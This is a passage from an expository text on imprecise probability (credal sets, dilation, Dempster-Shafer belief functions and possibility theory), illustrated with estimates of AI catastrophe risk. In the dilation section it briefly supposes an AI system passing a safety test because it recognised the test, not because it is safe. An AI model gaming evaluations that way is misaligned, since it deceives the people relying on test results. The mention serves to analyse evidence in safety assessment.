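The philosopher James Joyce, who thinks a credal set should include every distribution compatible with the evidence, accepts this result. He writes, "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", because learning requires some prior view about how data should change opinions. Inertia may be acceptable for one peculiar coin, but Vallinder argues that Joyce's principle leads to it almost everywhere, since nearly every distribution is compatible with having no evidence at all.

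One way out is to discard members that gave a very low probability to what then happened, but the result can then depend on the order in which evidence arrives. Another is to exclude stubborn members from the start. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* points out that such fixes seem to conflict with the principle that beliefs should reflect only the evidence, a main reason for using credal sets.

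Walley was less troubled, since he regarded vacuous sets as trivial models of complete ignorance and thought that sets close to vacuous could give reasonable results. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, likewise argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of credal sets. This seems right in practice, but an assessor who wants to learn from quiet years then has to choose something like s, which the evidence does not supply. Vallinder suggests that defenders of credal sets could make the weaker claim that a set need not go as far beyond the evidence as a single number does.

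### When evidence widens the range

New evidence can also make a range of probabilities wider, which is called dilation. The philosopher Roger White illustrates it with a fair coin and a proposition X about which an observer knows nothing. A friend who knows whether X is true paints over the coin's heads and tails markings and writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up. This means it landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so the observer's probability for heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the same range as for X, which is 0 to 1.

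Before the toss, every member of the observer's credal set gives heads a probability of 1/2. A member that gives X a probability of x therefore gives a probability of x/2 to X being true and the coin landing heads, and (1 − x)/2 to X being false and the coin landing tails. The coin shows "X" only in these two cases, so the probability that it shows "X" is 1/2. Given that "X" is showing, the probability of heads is x/2 divided by 1/2, which is x.

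A member that was nearly certain of X is now nearly certain of heads. Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, the observer's probability of heads has widened from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. If the coin had shown "not X", each member would have moved to 1 − x, and the range would have been the same.

White thinks this shows that something is wrong with credal sets. It seems strange that a statement the observer knows nothing about should disturb a firm opinion about a fair coin. The observer also knows before the toss that the range will be 0 to 1 whatever happens, and White argues that a rational person should already hold any opinion they know they will come to hold.

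The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing partly on Joyce, replies that the writing on the coin is irrelevant only to someone who gives X a probability of exactly 1/2, and that anyone else learns something about heads from it. A group of people with different opinions about X would agree about the coin before the toss and disagree afterwards, and none of them would have reasoned badly.

Joyce and others also deny that the observer ends up with the same opinion either way. If the coin shows "X", it landed heads only if X is true, and if it shows "not X", it landed heads only if X is false. The bounds are the same in both cases, but the credal sets differ.

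These replies explain why the range widens, but they do not solve the practical problem. For someone with a single probability, free information never makes a decision worse on average, which is why the engineers could welcome a test of their new valve. Dilation weakens that guarantee, and it could also affect safety tests for AI. If nobody knows whether a system passed a test because it is safe or because it recognised the test, the result may leave the assessor with a wider range than before. The width of a range is therefore an unreliable guide to how much evidence supports it.

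### Combining the estimates of several experts

An assessor may have to start with experts who disagree. Elkin argues in *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology* (2017) that equally competent people who disagree can respond by adopting a set of probabilities. There are several ways to form such a set.

If one group of experts puts the risk of catastrophe between 0.01% and 1%, and another puts it between 5% and 40%, no probability is acceptable to both. The union of their sets keeps every probability that either group accepts, so its bounds are 0.01% and 40%, with a gap between 1% and 5%. The convex hull adds every weighted average of the members, which fills the gap but leaves the bounds unchanged. Weighted pooling averages the two groups' bounds. With equal weights, it gives a range of about 2.5% to 20.5%, whose width is the average of the two original widths. If each group had given a single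 number, weighted pooling would also produce a single number, which would hide their disagreement.

Averaging can also make events dependent when the experts agree that they are independent. In the Stanford entry's example, both experts consider two events independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. They therefore put the probability of both events happening at 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18. But the average probability of each event is 1/2, so if the events were independent, the probability of both happening would be 1/4. The convex hull contains this average and others like it, so unlike the union, it includes distributions that both experts would reject.

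The drawback of the union is that adding an expert can widen it but never narrow it. A hundred experts at 5% and one at 50% produce the same bounds as one expert at each figure. Weighted pooling accounts for how many experts hold each view, but the weights have to be justified, and the track records of AI experts and superforecasters are too similar to help much with that.

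## Belief functions: leaving part of the evidence uncommitted

The theory of belief functions, or Dempster-Shafer theory, has a rule for combining two weak but independent pieces of evidence into a stronger case, which none of these ways of merging credal sets can do. An assessor takes each piece of evidence separately, decides which outcomes it supports and how strongly, and leaves the rest of its weight uncommitted. The assessor then combines the pieces using the rule.

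The theory began in statistics, where Ronald Fisher had proposed a disputed method for getting probabilities about an unknown quantity from data without a prior. Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, started from a probability distribution over the answers to one question and linked each answer to a set of possible answers to another question. Because the links lead to sets rather than single answers, the probabilities carry over to the second question only as lower and upper probabilities.

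Glenn Shafer took Dempster's course at Harvard in 1971. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls that he found the rules of probability convincing for frequencies but not for degrees of belief. He renamed Dempster's lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and applied them to evidence of any kind, including evidence that statisticians would not call data. His 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, began as an article about a technical conjecture. Few readers noticed the conjecture, but engineers and AI researchers adopted the simple rules in the book's opening chapters.

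### A die with three hidden faces

Suppose a fair die has one starred face, two blank faces, and three faces covered by stickers. Each covered face may be starred or blank. The frame for the next roll contains two outcomes, star and blank.

A mass function, m, gives each set of outcomes a weight of 0 or more. The weights add up to 1, and the empty set gets 0. Weight on a set of several outcomes supports the set as a whole, and the assessor does not have to divide it among the individual outcomes.

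The visible star has a 1/6 chance of landing upwards, so {star} gets a mass of 1/6. The two visible blanks give {blank} a mass of 2/6. There is a 3/6 chance that a hidden face lands upwards, but nobody knows what is on it, so {star, blank} gets a mass of 3/6.

The belief in an event A is the mass that supports it, and its plausibility is the mass that does not contradict it:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B that lies entirely within A

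Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B that shares an outcome with A

For a star, Bel is 1/6 and Pl is 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6. For a blank, Bel is 2/6 and Pl is 5/6. The plausibility of an event is always 1 minus the belief in its opposite, so either function determines the other.

Ellsberg's urn fits the same pattern, with a mass of 1/3 on red and 2/3 on "black or yellow". Black then has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 2/3, the same bounds that the urn's credal set gives. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (Cuzzolin, 2026) explains that every belief function determines a credal set, the set of all probability distributions that give each event a probability at least as high as its belief.

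An assessor who knows nothing puts all the mass on the whole frame. Catastrophe (C) then has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, however finely she divides the safe futures or the catastrophes. The three assessors who got different answers by spreading their probability evenly would have agreed if they had used this mass function instead.

### What a witness supports

The masses for the die come from known chances. For other evidence, Shafer (2016), in *Probability judgement*, imagines that a friend, Betty, tells him a tree limb has fallen on his car. He thinks there is a 0.9 probability that she is reliable, in which case a limb fell. If she is unreliable, a limb may or may not have fallen. Her statement therefore puts a mass of 0.9 on "a limb fell" and 0.1 on the whole frame. His belief that a limb fell is 0.9, and his belief that none fell is 0.

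The same reasoning applies to an accuser who is 80% reliable. The accusation puts 0.8 on guilt and 0.2 on "guilty or innocent", so innocence has a plausibility of 0.2 but a belief of 0. Doubts about the accuser are not evidence of innocence, as an alibi would be, because an unreliable accuser may still name the right person by luck or by copying someone else.

This distinction matters more when the evidence is weak. In *Two theories of probability*, Shafer describes an elderly neighbour's hesitant report that Shafer's house had once been the office of a quarry. Shafer gave the story a belief of 0.2 and its denial a belief of 0, because he had no evidence against it. A probability of 0.2 would have meant that the story was probably false.

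Walley interprets his bounds as prices, but Shafer compares evidence with a scale of imaginary witnesses. A belief of 0.3 in catastrophe then means that the evidence is as strong as the word of a witness who is reliable 30% of the time. This partly answers Cooke's complaint that advocates of alternatives to probability seldom explain what their numbers mean. But people make the comparison by intuition, and two careful assessors could place the same evidence at different points on the scale.

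Betty's 0.9 is an ordinary probability, and it comes from a reference class. Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), explains that the class consists of witnesses like her, even if none of them ever mentioned a tree. This is attractive when an event has no precedent, because somebody might still know how often a certain type of evidence has proved trustworthy.

### Dempster's rule of combination

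Suppose a second friend, Sally, who is also 0.9 reliable, says that no limb fell. To combine two mass functions, the assessor multiplies every mass in one by every mass in the other and assigns each product to the outcomes common to both sets.

| | Sally: no limb fell (0.9) | Sally: whole frame (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Betty: a limb fell (0.9)** | 0.81, nothing in common | 0.09, a limb fell |
| **Betty: whole frame (0.1)** | 0.09, no limb fell | 0.01, whole frame |

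The friends cannot both be reliable, so the assessor discards the 0.81. The remaining products add up to only 0.19, and dividing each by 0.19 makes the total 1 again. Each story ends up with a belief of 9/19, or about 0.47, and 1/19 stays uncommitted. In general, if K is the total of the discarded products,

m(A) = [the sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs X, Y whose common part is A] / (1 − K).

If Sally agrees with Betty, there is no conflict. The only product that does not support the fallen limb is 0.1 × 0.1, so belief in the fallen limb rises to 0.99. The clergyman George Hooper published this calculation for agreeing witnesses in 1699.

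The rule also prevents an implausible statement from Betty from automatically earning a belief of 0.9. If she said that a spaceship had landed on the car, Shafer's other experience would count as separate evidence. If that experience supports "no spaceship" with a mass of 0.999, combining it with her statement leaves a belief in the spaceship of less than 0.01.

Shafer used belief functions to judge whether a room with a concrete floor in his Kansas house was older than one with an oak floor. He had five pieces of evidence, such as the footing under a partition and some stubs of timber in the attic, and gave them strengths from 0.08 to 0.98. Combining them produced 32 products and a belief of 0.98 that the concrete room came first. He also did a Bayesian analysis, for which he had to base his prior on one item and estimate how likely the others were under each hypothesis. It also gave 0.98,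 because the choice of method hardly matters when the evidence is this strong and consistent.

### Why the sources must be independent

Multiplying the masses makes sense only if the sources' errors are independent. In Shafer's example, Betty and Sally both report hearing a burglar. If a dog made the noise, it could have fooled both of them, and their agreement then justifies a degree of belief in a burglar much lower than 0.99.

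He can still use the rule if he treats the dog as a separate uncertainty. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dog was in the house and would have misled both friends. Otherwise, each friend has a 90% chance of being reliable, independently of the other. The belief in a burglar is then 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79. This belief could never exceed 0.8, however many friends heard the same noise.

The error can be much larger with many weak sources. Ten independent witnesses who each deserve a belief of 0.2 together justify a belief of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89. If all ten are repeating one rumour, they justify only 0.2. This is a serious danger when combining the judgements of AI experts, who have often read the same arguments.

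### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. One gives meningitis a mass of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses for each pair of diagnoses and discards the pairs that contradict each other. Only the pair in which both doctors diagnose a tumour remains, with a mass of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule then rescales the remaining mass to 1, which makes the tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

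Multiplying the doctors' figures as ordinary probabilities and rescaling them would give the same answer. Each doctor has given the other's main diagnosis a mass of 0, which rules it out. If both doctors are infallible, the tumour is the only disease left. But nobody would believe that both are infallible after hearing them disagree so sharply.

Ronald Yager's rule moves all the conflicting mass to the whole frame instead of discarding it. The tumour then has a belief of 0.0001 but a plausibility of 1, so the result no longer reflects the doctors' agreement that a tumour is unlikely. Dubois and Prade move each conflicting product to the union of the two sets that conflict. The largest product, 0.9801, goes to "meningitis or concussion", and the plausibility of a tumour falls to about 0.02. This seems closer to how a sensible listener would conclude that one of the doctors is probably right.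 But with three or more sources, the results of both rules can depend on the order in which the analyst combines them, whereas Dempster's rule gives the same result in any order.

Discounting changes the inputs and keeps Dempster's rule. *Theory of belief functions* (Martin, 2010) gives the formula, in which the analyst multiplies each mass by the source's reliability and moves the remainder to the whole frame. If each doctor is 90% reliable, the first doctor's masses become 0.891 for meningitis, 0.009 for a tumour and 0.1 for the whole frame. After combination, meningitis and concussion each have a belief of about 47% and the tumour about 1%.

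| Method | Tumour: Bel to Pl | Meningitis: Bel to Pl |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 100% to 100% | 0% to 0% |
| Yager | 0.01% to 100% | 0% to 99.99% |
| Dubois-Prade | 0.01% to 2% | 0% to 99% |
| 90% discount, then Dempster | 1% to 6% | 47% to 52% |

The exact reliability matters little, because the paradox arises only if the doctors are treated as almost perfectly reliable. Even at 99% reliability, the belief in a tumour is only about 1.5%. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a software package for belief functions, avoids the paradox differently, by representing the problem as a small network and applying Dempster's rule to that. In this case, the result is the same as under the Dubois-Prade rule.

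Zadeh himself wanted to forbid such combinations. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) treat masses as shares of a population. They imagine a table with a row for each person and a column for each source's record of that person. Two mass functions can be combined only if some table fits both and has no row with contradictory entries. The doctors' mass functions fail this test because every "meningitis" in one column would sit beside a contradictory diagnosis in the other.

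Betty and Sally would fail it too when they disagree, since at least 80% of the rows would contain a contradiction. That seems too strict, because their reliabilities come from two separate track records and do not describe shares of one population. Yen (2013) replied to Zadeh in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* with a different model based on conditional distributions, in which the restriction does not affect Dempster's rule.

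### Are belief and plausibility bounds on a probability?

For the partly hidden die, Bel and Pl are the smallest and largest chances of a star that fit what the observer knows. Judea Pearl objected that they may no longer be these bounds once new evidence comes in. The three prisoners puzzle, which he and Shafer discussed, shows why.

Art knows that one of three prisoners (himself, Bob and Carl) will be executed, and he gives each a probability of 1/3. A guard who knows which one agrees to name one of the other two who will be released, and he names Carl. If Art is the one who will be executed, the guard could have named either Bob or Carl, and Art has no idea how the guard would have chosen.

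Before the guard speaks, Art assigns a mass of 1/3 to "Bob dies and the guard names Carl" and 1/3 to "Carl dies and the guard names Bob". He assigns the last 1/3 to "Art dies and the guard names Bob or Carl", without dividing it between the two names. When the guard names Carl, this rules out the case in which Carl dies. Dempster's rule rescales the other two masses to 1/2 each, so the belief and plausibility of Art's execution are both 1/2.

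If q is the chance that the guard names Carl when Art is to die, the probability that Art will die is q/(1 + q). A credal set that allows any q from 0 to 1 therefore puts this probability anywhere from 0 to 1/2, so the belief of 1/2 is not a lower bound on it. Dempster's updating would also have given 1/2 if the guard had named Bob, so Art's belief that he will die would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name he heard. Cuzzolin notes that, in general, the ranges from Dempster's updating lie inside those from applying Bayes' rule to every member of the credal set, so they can be too narrow for someone who wants bounds on a probability.

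Pearl thought that one of two possible answers should not raise a belief if the other answer would have raised it too. Shafer, citing Nic Wilson, notes that credal sets also break this principle. Art's credal set widens from exactly 1/3 to a range of 0 to 1/2 whichever name he hears, which is a case of dilation.

Shafer also replies that Dempster's rule does not apply to the puzzle. The rule needs sources that are independent and do not interact in a biased way. The guard would never name Art, so his choice of what to reveal is systematically biased. Art's probabilities also describe a random choice of who will die, whereas Betty's reliability does not determine whether a limb falls.

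Shafer replies more broadly that he never meant Bel as a bound on a chance, and that he chose the name "belief function" partly to prevent that reading. For testimony like Betty's, he calls the matching credal set "a purely mathematical construct, with no conceptual significance". Pearl describes Bel as the probability that the evidence proves a proposition, and thinks people should care more about the probability that the proposition is true. Shafer answers that sometimes nobody can construct a convincing probability of that kind.

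This position is consistent, but it makes belief functions harder to use in public decisions. If a panel reports a belief of 0.02 in catastrophe and a plausibility of 0.3, a minister will naturally conclude that the risk is between 2% and 30%. On Shafer's reading, the panel has only described how much its evidence supports catastrophe and how much it supports safety.

### Conflict as a sign of a missing outcome

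Philippe Smets went further than Shafer and rejected any probabilistic interpretation of belief functions. In his transferable belief model, masses represent only support, and new evidence transfers them from larger sets to smaller ones. An assessor converts the masses to probabilities only when she has to make a decision.

Smets also left out the last step of Dempster's rule, renormalisation, so the conflicting mass stays on the empty set as a warning. In Zadeh's example of the two doctors, 0.9999 of the mass stays there and only 0.0001 goes to the tumour. The conflict may arise because the frame is incomplete and the patient has a fourth disease that neither doctor considered. Renormalising would hide this possibility, because it assumes that the patient has one of the three listed diseases.

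This could be useful for AI risk, since nobody can be sure they have listed every way a catastrophe might happen. But it works only for frames that could be incomplete, such as a list of causes. If the frame is just catastrophe and no catastrophe (S), nothing can be missing, and mass on the empty set must have another explanation, such as an unreliable source. Even with a list of causes, the conflict alone does not show which explanation is right.

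### Turning masses into one probability

Three common methods convert a mass function into a single probability for each outcome. Smets used the pignistic probability, from the Latin *pignus*, a wager. It removes any mass on the empty set, rescales the rest, and divides the mass on each set equally among the set's members. Normalised belief divides the Bel of each single outcome by the sum of Bel over all single outcomes. Normalised plausibility does the same with Pl.

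The three methods give similar answers for the die but not for a case with little evidence. Suppose an assessor puts a mass of 0.02 on catastrophe, 0.08 on no catastrophe and 0.9 on the whole frame. She then splits "no catastrophe" in two, according to whether humans ever lose control of AI for a time. Her evidence does not distinguish between these two parts, so the 0.08 stays on the two parts together.

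| Conversion | Star on the die | Catastrophe, with S whole | Catastrophe, with S split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pignistic | 42% | 47% | 32% |
| Normalised belief | 33% | 20% | 100% |
| Normalised plausibility | 44% | 48% | 32% |

Normalised belief gives an absurd result after the split, because C is now the only single outcome with any mass of its own. The other two methods have the same problem as spreading probability evenly, since most of their 47% or 48% comes from dividing up the uncommitted mass. An assessor with almost no evidence of catastrophe would report nearly even odds, and could lower that figure by a third just by describing safety in more detail.

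Pignistic and plausibility-based probabilities each have a technical advantage. The pignistic probability of an event always lies between its Bel and its Pl, and averaging two mass functions before or after the conversion gives the same result. With normalised plausibility, combining masses by Dempster's rule and then converting gives the same result as converting first, then multiplying the probabilities and rescaling. When Betty and Sally agree, each one's statement converts to a probability of 10/11 that a limb fell, and both orders give a combined probability of 100/101. The pignistic method gives 0.997 when the statements are converted first and 0.995 when they are combined first.

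But normalised plausibility can fall below Bel. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses one of three suspects, only one of whom can be guilty, the plausibilities are 1, 0.2 and 0.2. Normalising them gives the accused suspect a probability of guilt of 1/1.4, or 71%, although the belief in their guilt is 80%.

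## Possibility theory: grading what has not been ruled out

The plausibilities of the three suspects' guilt (1, 0.2 and 0.2) also form a possibility distribution, which grades each outcome by how little evidence there is against it. The witness has given no evidence against the accused suspect's guilt, but some against the guilt of the other two. Possibility theory uses only grades like these, so it is simpler than the theory of belief functions but can represent fewer kinds of evidence.

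### From potential surprise to possibility

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle developed the idea from the 1940s onwards. He was interested in decisions such as founding a company, which nobody can repeat under the same conditions to see how often they succeed. He proposed that people grade each outcome by how surprised they would be if it happened, given how they see the world now. This potential surprise runs from 0, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum of, say, 10, for one that seems impossible.

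Degrees of surprise need not add up to a fixed total. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, argues that this suits risk analysis, where the list of scenarios is never complete. An analyst who uses probability can add "something else" to the list, but must decide how much probability to reserve for it. People tend to reserve too little. For example, when asked how likely they are to be late tomorrow, they may give a lower figure than the sum of their figures for oversleeping, heavy traffic and other causes. If a new scenario needs more probability than the analyst reserved, the other probabilities have to fall. With potential surprise, the analyst can add the scenario without changing the other figures.

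This is convenient, but unlisted scenarios still matter. If an AI catastrophe from a cause nobody has listed would not surprise her at all, her potential surprise at a catastrophe is 0, whatever she thinks of the listed causes. If it would surprise her, she has to decide how much, which may be no easier than reserving a probability for it.

Lotfi Zadeh reached a similar theory through fuzzy sets, in which things can belong to a category by degrees. A 28-year-old, for example, might count as "young" to degree 0.7. *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* (Zadeh, 1978) proposed that if all we know about John's age is that he is young, the possibility that he is 28 is also 0.7. In another example, Hans could easily eat three eggs for breakfast, so the possibility that he does is 1, but the probability might be only 0.1. An event can therefore be possible but improbable, although any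 impossible event is also improbable.

Possibility can describe what someone is able to do, as with Hans, or what someone knows, as with Shackle's potential surprise. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, whose 1988 book developed possibility theory into a general account of uncertainty, cover both senses, but an assessor of AI risk needs the second.

### Possibility and necessity

A possibility distribution, π, gives each outcome in the frame a grade from 0 (ruled out) to 1 (nothing against it). At least one outcome must have a grade of 1, because the frame is supposed to be complete. An event then has two measures:

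Pos(A) = the highest π(u) among the outcomes u in A

Nec(A) = 1 − Pos(not A)

The necessity of an event is therefore high when its opposite is nearly impossible. For the three suspects, the accused person's guilt has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. The guilt of one of the other two has a possibility of 0.2, not 0.4, and a necessity of 0. In general,

Pos(A or B) = max(Pos(A), Pos(B))

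Nec(A and B) = min(Nec(A), Nec(B)).

The main difference from probability is that an event and its opposite can both be fully possible. An assessor who knows nothing gives catastrophe (C) and no catastrophe (S) a grade of 1 each. Both have a necessity of 0, so she has committed to neither. If she divides the safe futures in two, each part also gets a 1, and her figures for C stay the same.

But she cannot report some evidence for C and some for S. Since one outcome always has a grade of 1, either C or S has a possibility of 1, and the other has a necessity of 0. A panel with a belief of 0.02 in catastrophe and a plausibility of 0.3 would have to lower its belief to 0. Dubois and Prade, in *Possibility Theory and Its Applications*, mention that the philosopher L. J. Cohen wanted this property for legal proof, because a court should not regard both guilt and innocence as partly proved. The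 property seems less suitable for a panel that has weak arguments on both sides.

A mass function can be turned into a possibility distribution without losing information only if the sets that carry mass are nested, each lying inside the next. The accusation meets this condition because the set containing only the accused suspect lies inside the set of all three. The partly hidden die does not, because "star" and "blank" both carry mass and neither contains the other.

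### Rankings, bounds and likelihoods

The simplest reading of the grades is ordinal, meaning that only their order matters. Grades of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 could then be replaced by "expected", "surprising" and "very surprising". An assessor can still use the max and min rules and conclude that one event is more plausible than another, but she cannot multiply or average the grades, or treat 0.5 as a probability.

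Pos and Nec can be read numerically as upper and lower probabilities. Dubois and Prade examined this connection in a 1992 paper and summarise it in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions* (2015). Every possibility distribution determines a credal set, which contains all the probability distributions that give no event a probability above its Pos. An event's Pos and Nec are the highest and lowest probabilities that the distributions in this set give it, and they satisfy Walley's coherence condition. A minister can take Pos(C) = 0.3 to mean that the risk is at most 30% only if Pos is read this way.

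The choice of reading also affects how an assessor responds to new evidence. Suppose three outcomes have grades of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and she discovers that the first is false. On the ordinal reading, she raises the second to 1 and leaves the third at 0.2. The usual numerical rule, a special case of Dempster's rule, divides both remaining grades by 0.5, so the third becomes 0.4. If she applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the credal set, the third outcome can have any probability from 0 to 1, so 0.4 is not a guaranteed upper bound. For example, one distribution in the set gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.9, 0 and 0.1, which makes the third certain once the first is excluded.

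*A semantics for possibility theory based on likelihoods* (Dubois, Moral and Prade, 1995) proposed another numerical reading of the grades. In its simplest form, a hypothesis's grade is the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, divided by the highest probability of the data under any of the hypotheses. The new valve sticks either 1% or 49% of the time. If it sticks on its first operation, the 49% hypothesis gets a grade of 1 and the 1% hypothesis gets 0.01/0.49, or about 0.02.

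The engineers need no prior to assign the grade of 0.02, which means only that the result was 49 times as likely under the other hypothesis. The grade is not an upper bound on the probability that the valve is the 1% kind. An engineer who was initially 90% sure that it was should still be about 16% sure after seeing the result.

Likelihoods also provide grades when an event has never happened. After n years without a catastrophe, a yearly risk of p has a grade of (1 − p)ⁿ. After 70 such years, a 1% yearly risk has a grade of 0.49 and a 5% risk has a grade of 0.03. If only the past five years are counted, the grades are 0.95 and 0.77. Unlike Walley's model, this method doesn't require the assessor to choose s, but the assessor still has to decide which years to count.

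### Building a distribution from an expert's intervals

Experts often find it easier to give intervals than grades. If an expert is sure that a quantity lies between a and b, and 66% confident that it lies in a narrower interval from c to d, its grade is

- 1 from c to d
- 0.34 in the rest of the interval from a to b
- 0 outside a to b.

Le Cozannet, Manceau and Rohmer (2017), in *Bounding probabilistic sea-level projections within the framework of the possibility theory*, used this method for sea-level rise. The 0.34 is 1 − 0.66, the highest probability that the quantity lies outside the narrower interval. Every value there gets the full 0.34 because the expert has not said how that probability is distributed, so all of it could fall on one value.

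Suppose an expert estimates the first year in which AI systems will be able to make their own chips without human workers. She is sure it will be between 2028 and 2060, and 66% confident that it will be between 2036 and 2050. The years from 2036 to 2050 get a grade of 1, and the other years from 2028 to 2060 get 0.34.

The years before 2035 that she has not ruled out all have a grade of 0.34, so the possibility of arrival before 2035 is 0.34. The years from 2035 onwards include some with a grade of 1, so its necessity is 1 − 1, or 0. The probability that the capability arrives before 2035 is therefore between 0 and 34%. The same calculation for other dates gives:

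| Capability arrives before | Nec | Pos |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0 | 0 |
| 2035 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2045 | 0 | 1 |
| 2055 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 2061 | 1 | 1 |

The bounds for 2045 are vacuous because 2045 falls inside the interval in which she is 66% confident, and she has not said which part of that interval is more likely. More intervals would help narrow the bounds. For example, if she were also 30% confident in 2038 to 2043, the necessity of arrival before 2045 would rise to 0.3.

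The two columns form a p-box, but Le Cozannet and colleagues note that a p-box made this way is less precise than the possibility distribution. For example, the p-box allows a 34% chance of arrival before 2036, a 34% chance after 2050 and only a 32% chance in between, even though the expert gave the middle period at least 66%.

The method also loses information when the expert gives more detail than it can use. Analysts often ask for two values, one that the quantity has a 5% chance of falling below and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The matching possibility distribution keeps only the 10% chance of falling outside that interval, so Dubois and Prade call it a weak form of what the expert said. If the quantity were an arrival date, the upper probability of an unusually early arrival would double from 5% to 10%.

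Few people can be sure that AI will ever make chips without human workers. An expert who is not sure has to include "never" within her outer limits. If "never" lies outside her 66% interval, it also gets a possibility of 0.34, and the necessity of arrival before 2061 falls from 1 to 0.66.

### Merging several sources

Suppose a second expert is sure that the capability will arrive between 2027 and 2045, and 66% confident that it will arrive between 2029 and 2034. The assessor could give each year the lower of the two experts' grades. This rule suits sources that are all reliable, because it excludes every year that any of them excludes. The sources need not be independent, but if they are, she can multiply the grades instead, so that a year both experts doubt gets a lower grade than either gave it.

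Here the minimum is 0.34 for every year from 2028 to 2045 and 0 for all others. No year has a grade of 1, which indicates that the experts conflict. Dividing by 0.34 restores a valid distribution but hides the conflict, much as renormalisation does in Dempster's rule.

If the assessor thinks at least one expert is reliable but does not know which, taking the higher grade is safer because it keeps both experts' favoured periods at 1. She could also average the experts' bounds, as in weighted pooling.

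| Source or method | Before 2035: Nec to Pos | After 2045: Nec to Pos |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0 to 0.34 | 0 to 1 |
| Second expert | 0.66 to 1 | 0 to 0 |
| Minimum, rescaled | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0 |
| Maximum | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Average of bounds | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0 to 0.5 |

Taking the minimum excludes every year after 2045 because one expert did, although the conflict between the experts suggests that at least one of them is overconfident. Averaging suits a large panel, as it does with credal sets, but here it gives a necessity of 0.33 and a possibility of 0.67. No possibility distribution can produce those values, because an event with necessity above 0 must have a possibility of 1. An assessor who averages would therefore have to continue with belief functions or credal sets.

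The maximum becomes useless with many sources, because almost every outcome is fully possible according to at least one of them. Dubois and Prade describe a compromise that takes the minimum within each group of sources that agree and the maximum across the groups. This would suit the two camps in the adversarial collaboration, because it would keep both positions without treating every participant's estimate as a separate alternative.

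Even when experts broadly agree, taking the minimum of their grades can overstate what they know. Suppose a third expert is 66% confident in 2040 to 2055 and sure of a range that includes every year from 2036 to 2055. Taking the minimum of her grades and the first expert's gives the overlap, 2040 to 2050, a necessity of 0.66. But both experts' statements would also be true if the chances were 34% for 2036 to 2039, 32% for 2040 to 2050 and 34% for 2051 to 2055. Their statements guarantee only 32% for the overlap, so 0.66 is not a safe lower probability. The minimum does give correct bounds for one expert's nested intervals.

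### Ha-Duong's possible futures

Planners who write scenarios often refuse to give them probabilities. Any precisely described future, plausible or far-fetched, has a probability close to 0 because so many variations are possible. Ha-Duong (2006), in *Scenarios, probability and possible futures*, proposed giving each scenario a possibility instead. The scenario's necessity is still 0, but its possibility can be anything up to 1.

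Ha-Duong defines the grade in terms of bets. Someone who gives a horse a possibility of 0.3 of winning will never bet on it, and will bet against it only if they stand to win more than 3/7 of their stake, since that bet is favourable whenever the horse's chance of winning is 30% or less.

An analyst who presents two to four futures should include at least one with a possibility of 1, so that the audience finds the set credible. The futures should be as different as possible, but none should be clearly more probable than another, or planners will dismiss the less probable one. Ha-Duong concludes that in a set of n futures, the most extreme ones should have a possibility of about 1/n (about 1/3 for three futures), because all n could then be equally probable.

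This is reasonable advice for choosing scenarios that planners will take seriously, but it would work badly for AI catastrophe. An assessor whose upper probability for catastrophe is 10% would have to leave catastrophe out of any set of fewer than ten futures. Risk assessment has to include some outcomes that are clearly less probable than others because they would be much worse.

### Where the grades come from

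Cooke's question about what a "degree of possibility" could mean for the Loch Ness monster now has several answers, which are not equivalent. A grade of 0.34 can give a hypothesis's position in a ranking, set a limit on its probability, or indicate that a rival hypothesis predicted the evidence about three times as well. Zadeh admitted that our intuition about how possibilities behave "is not very reliable". If an assessor reports a grade without saying what it means, most readers will probably take it for a probability.

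Degrees of possibility are also easily confused with degrees of membership in a fuzzy set. If we know John is 28, "John is young" is true to degree 0.7, and there is no uncertainty about his age. If we know only that he is young, 0.7 is the possibility that he is 28. Similarly, people might disagree about whether an AI accident that killed 50,000 people was a "catastrophe", but that disagreement is about the meaning of the word and doesn't affect how possible such an accident is.

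Shackle's method grades outcomes by asking people how surprising they would find them. Derbyshire cites a 2025 trial in which participants gave more extreme values when asked for surprising ones than when asked for values that were "extreme, yet still probable". Questions about surprise may therefore help people to consider worse outcomes. But the scale has no external standard, so two people who would be equally surprised by an outcome may grade it differently.

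Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001), in *New semantics for quantitative possibility theory*, tied the grades to betting. They assume that a person's betting prices are pignistic probabilities, which come from dividing uncommitted mass equally, and they look for the least informative mass function that would produce those prices. It always corresponds to a possibility distribution, in which the grade of outcome i is

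π(i) = the sum of min(pᵢ, pⱼ) over all outcomes j.

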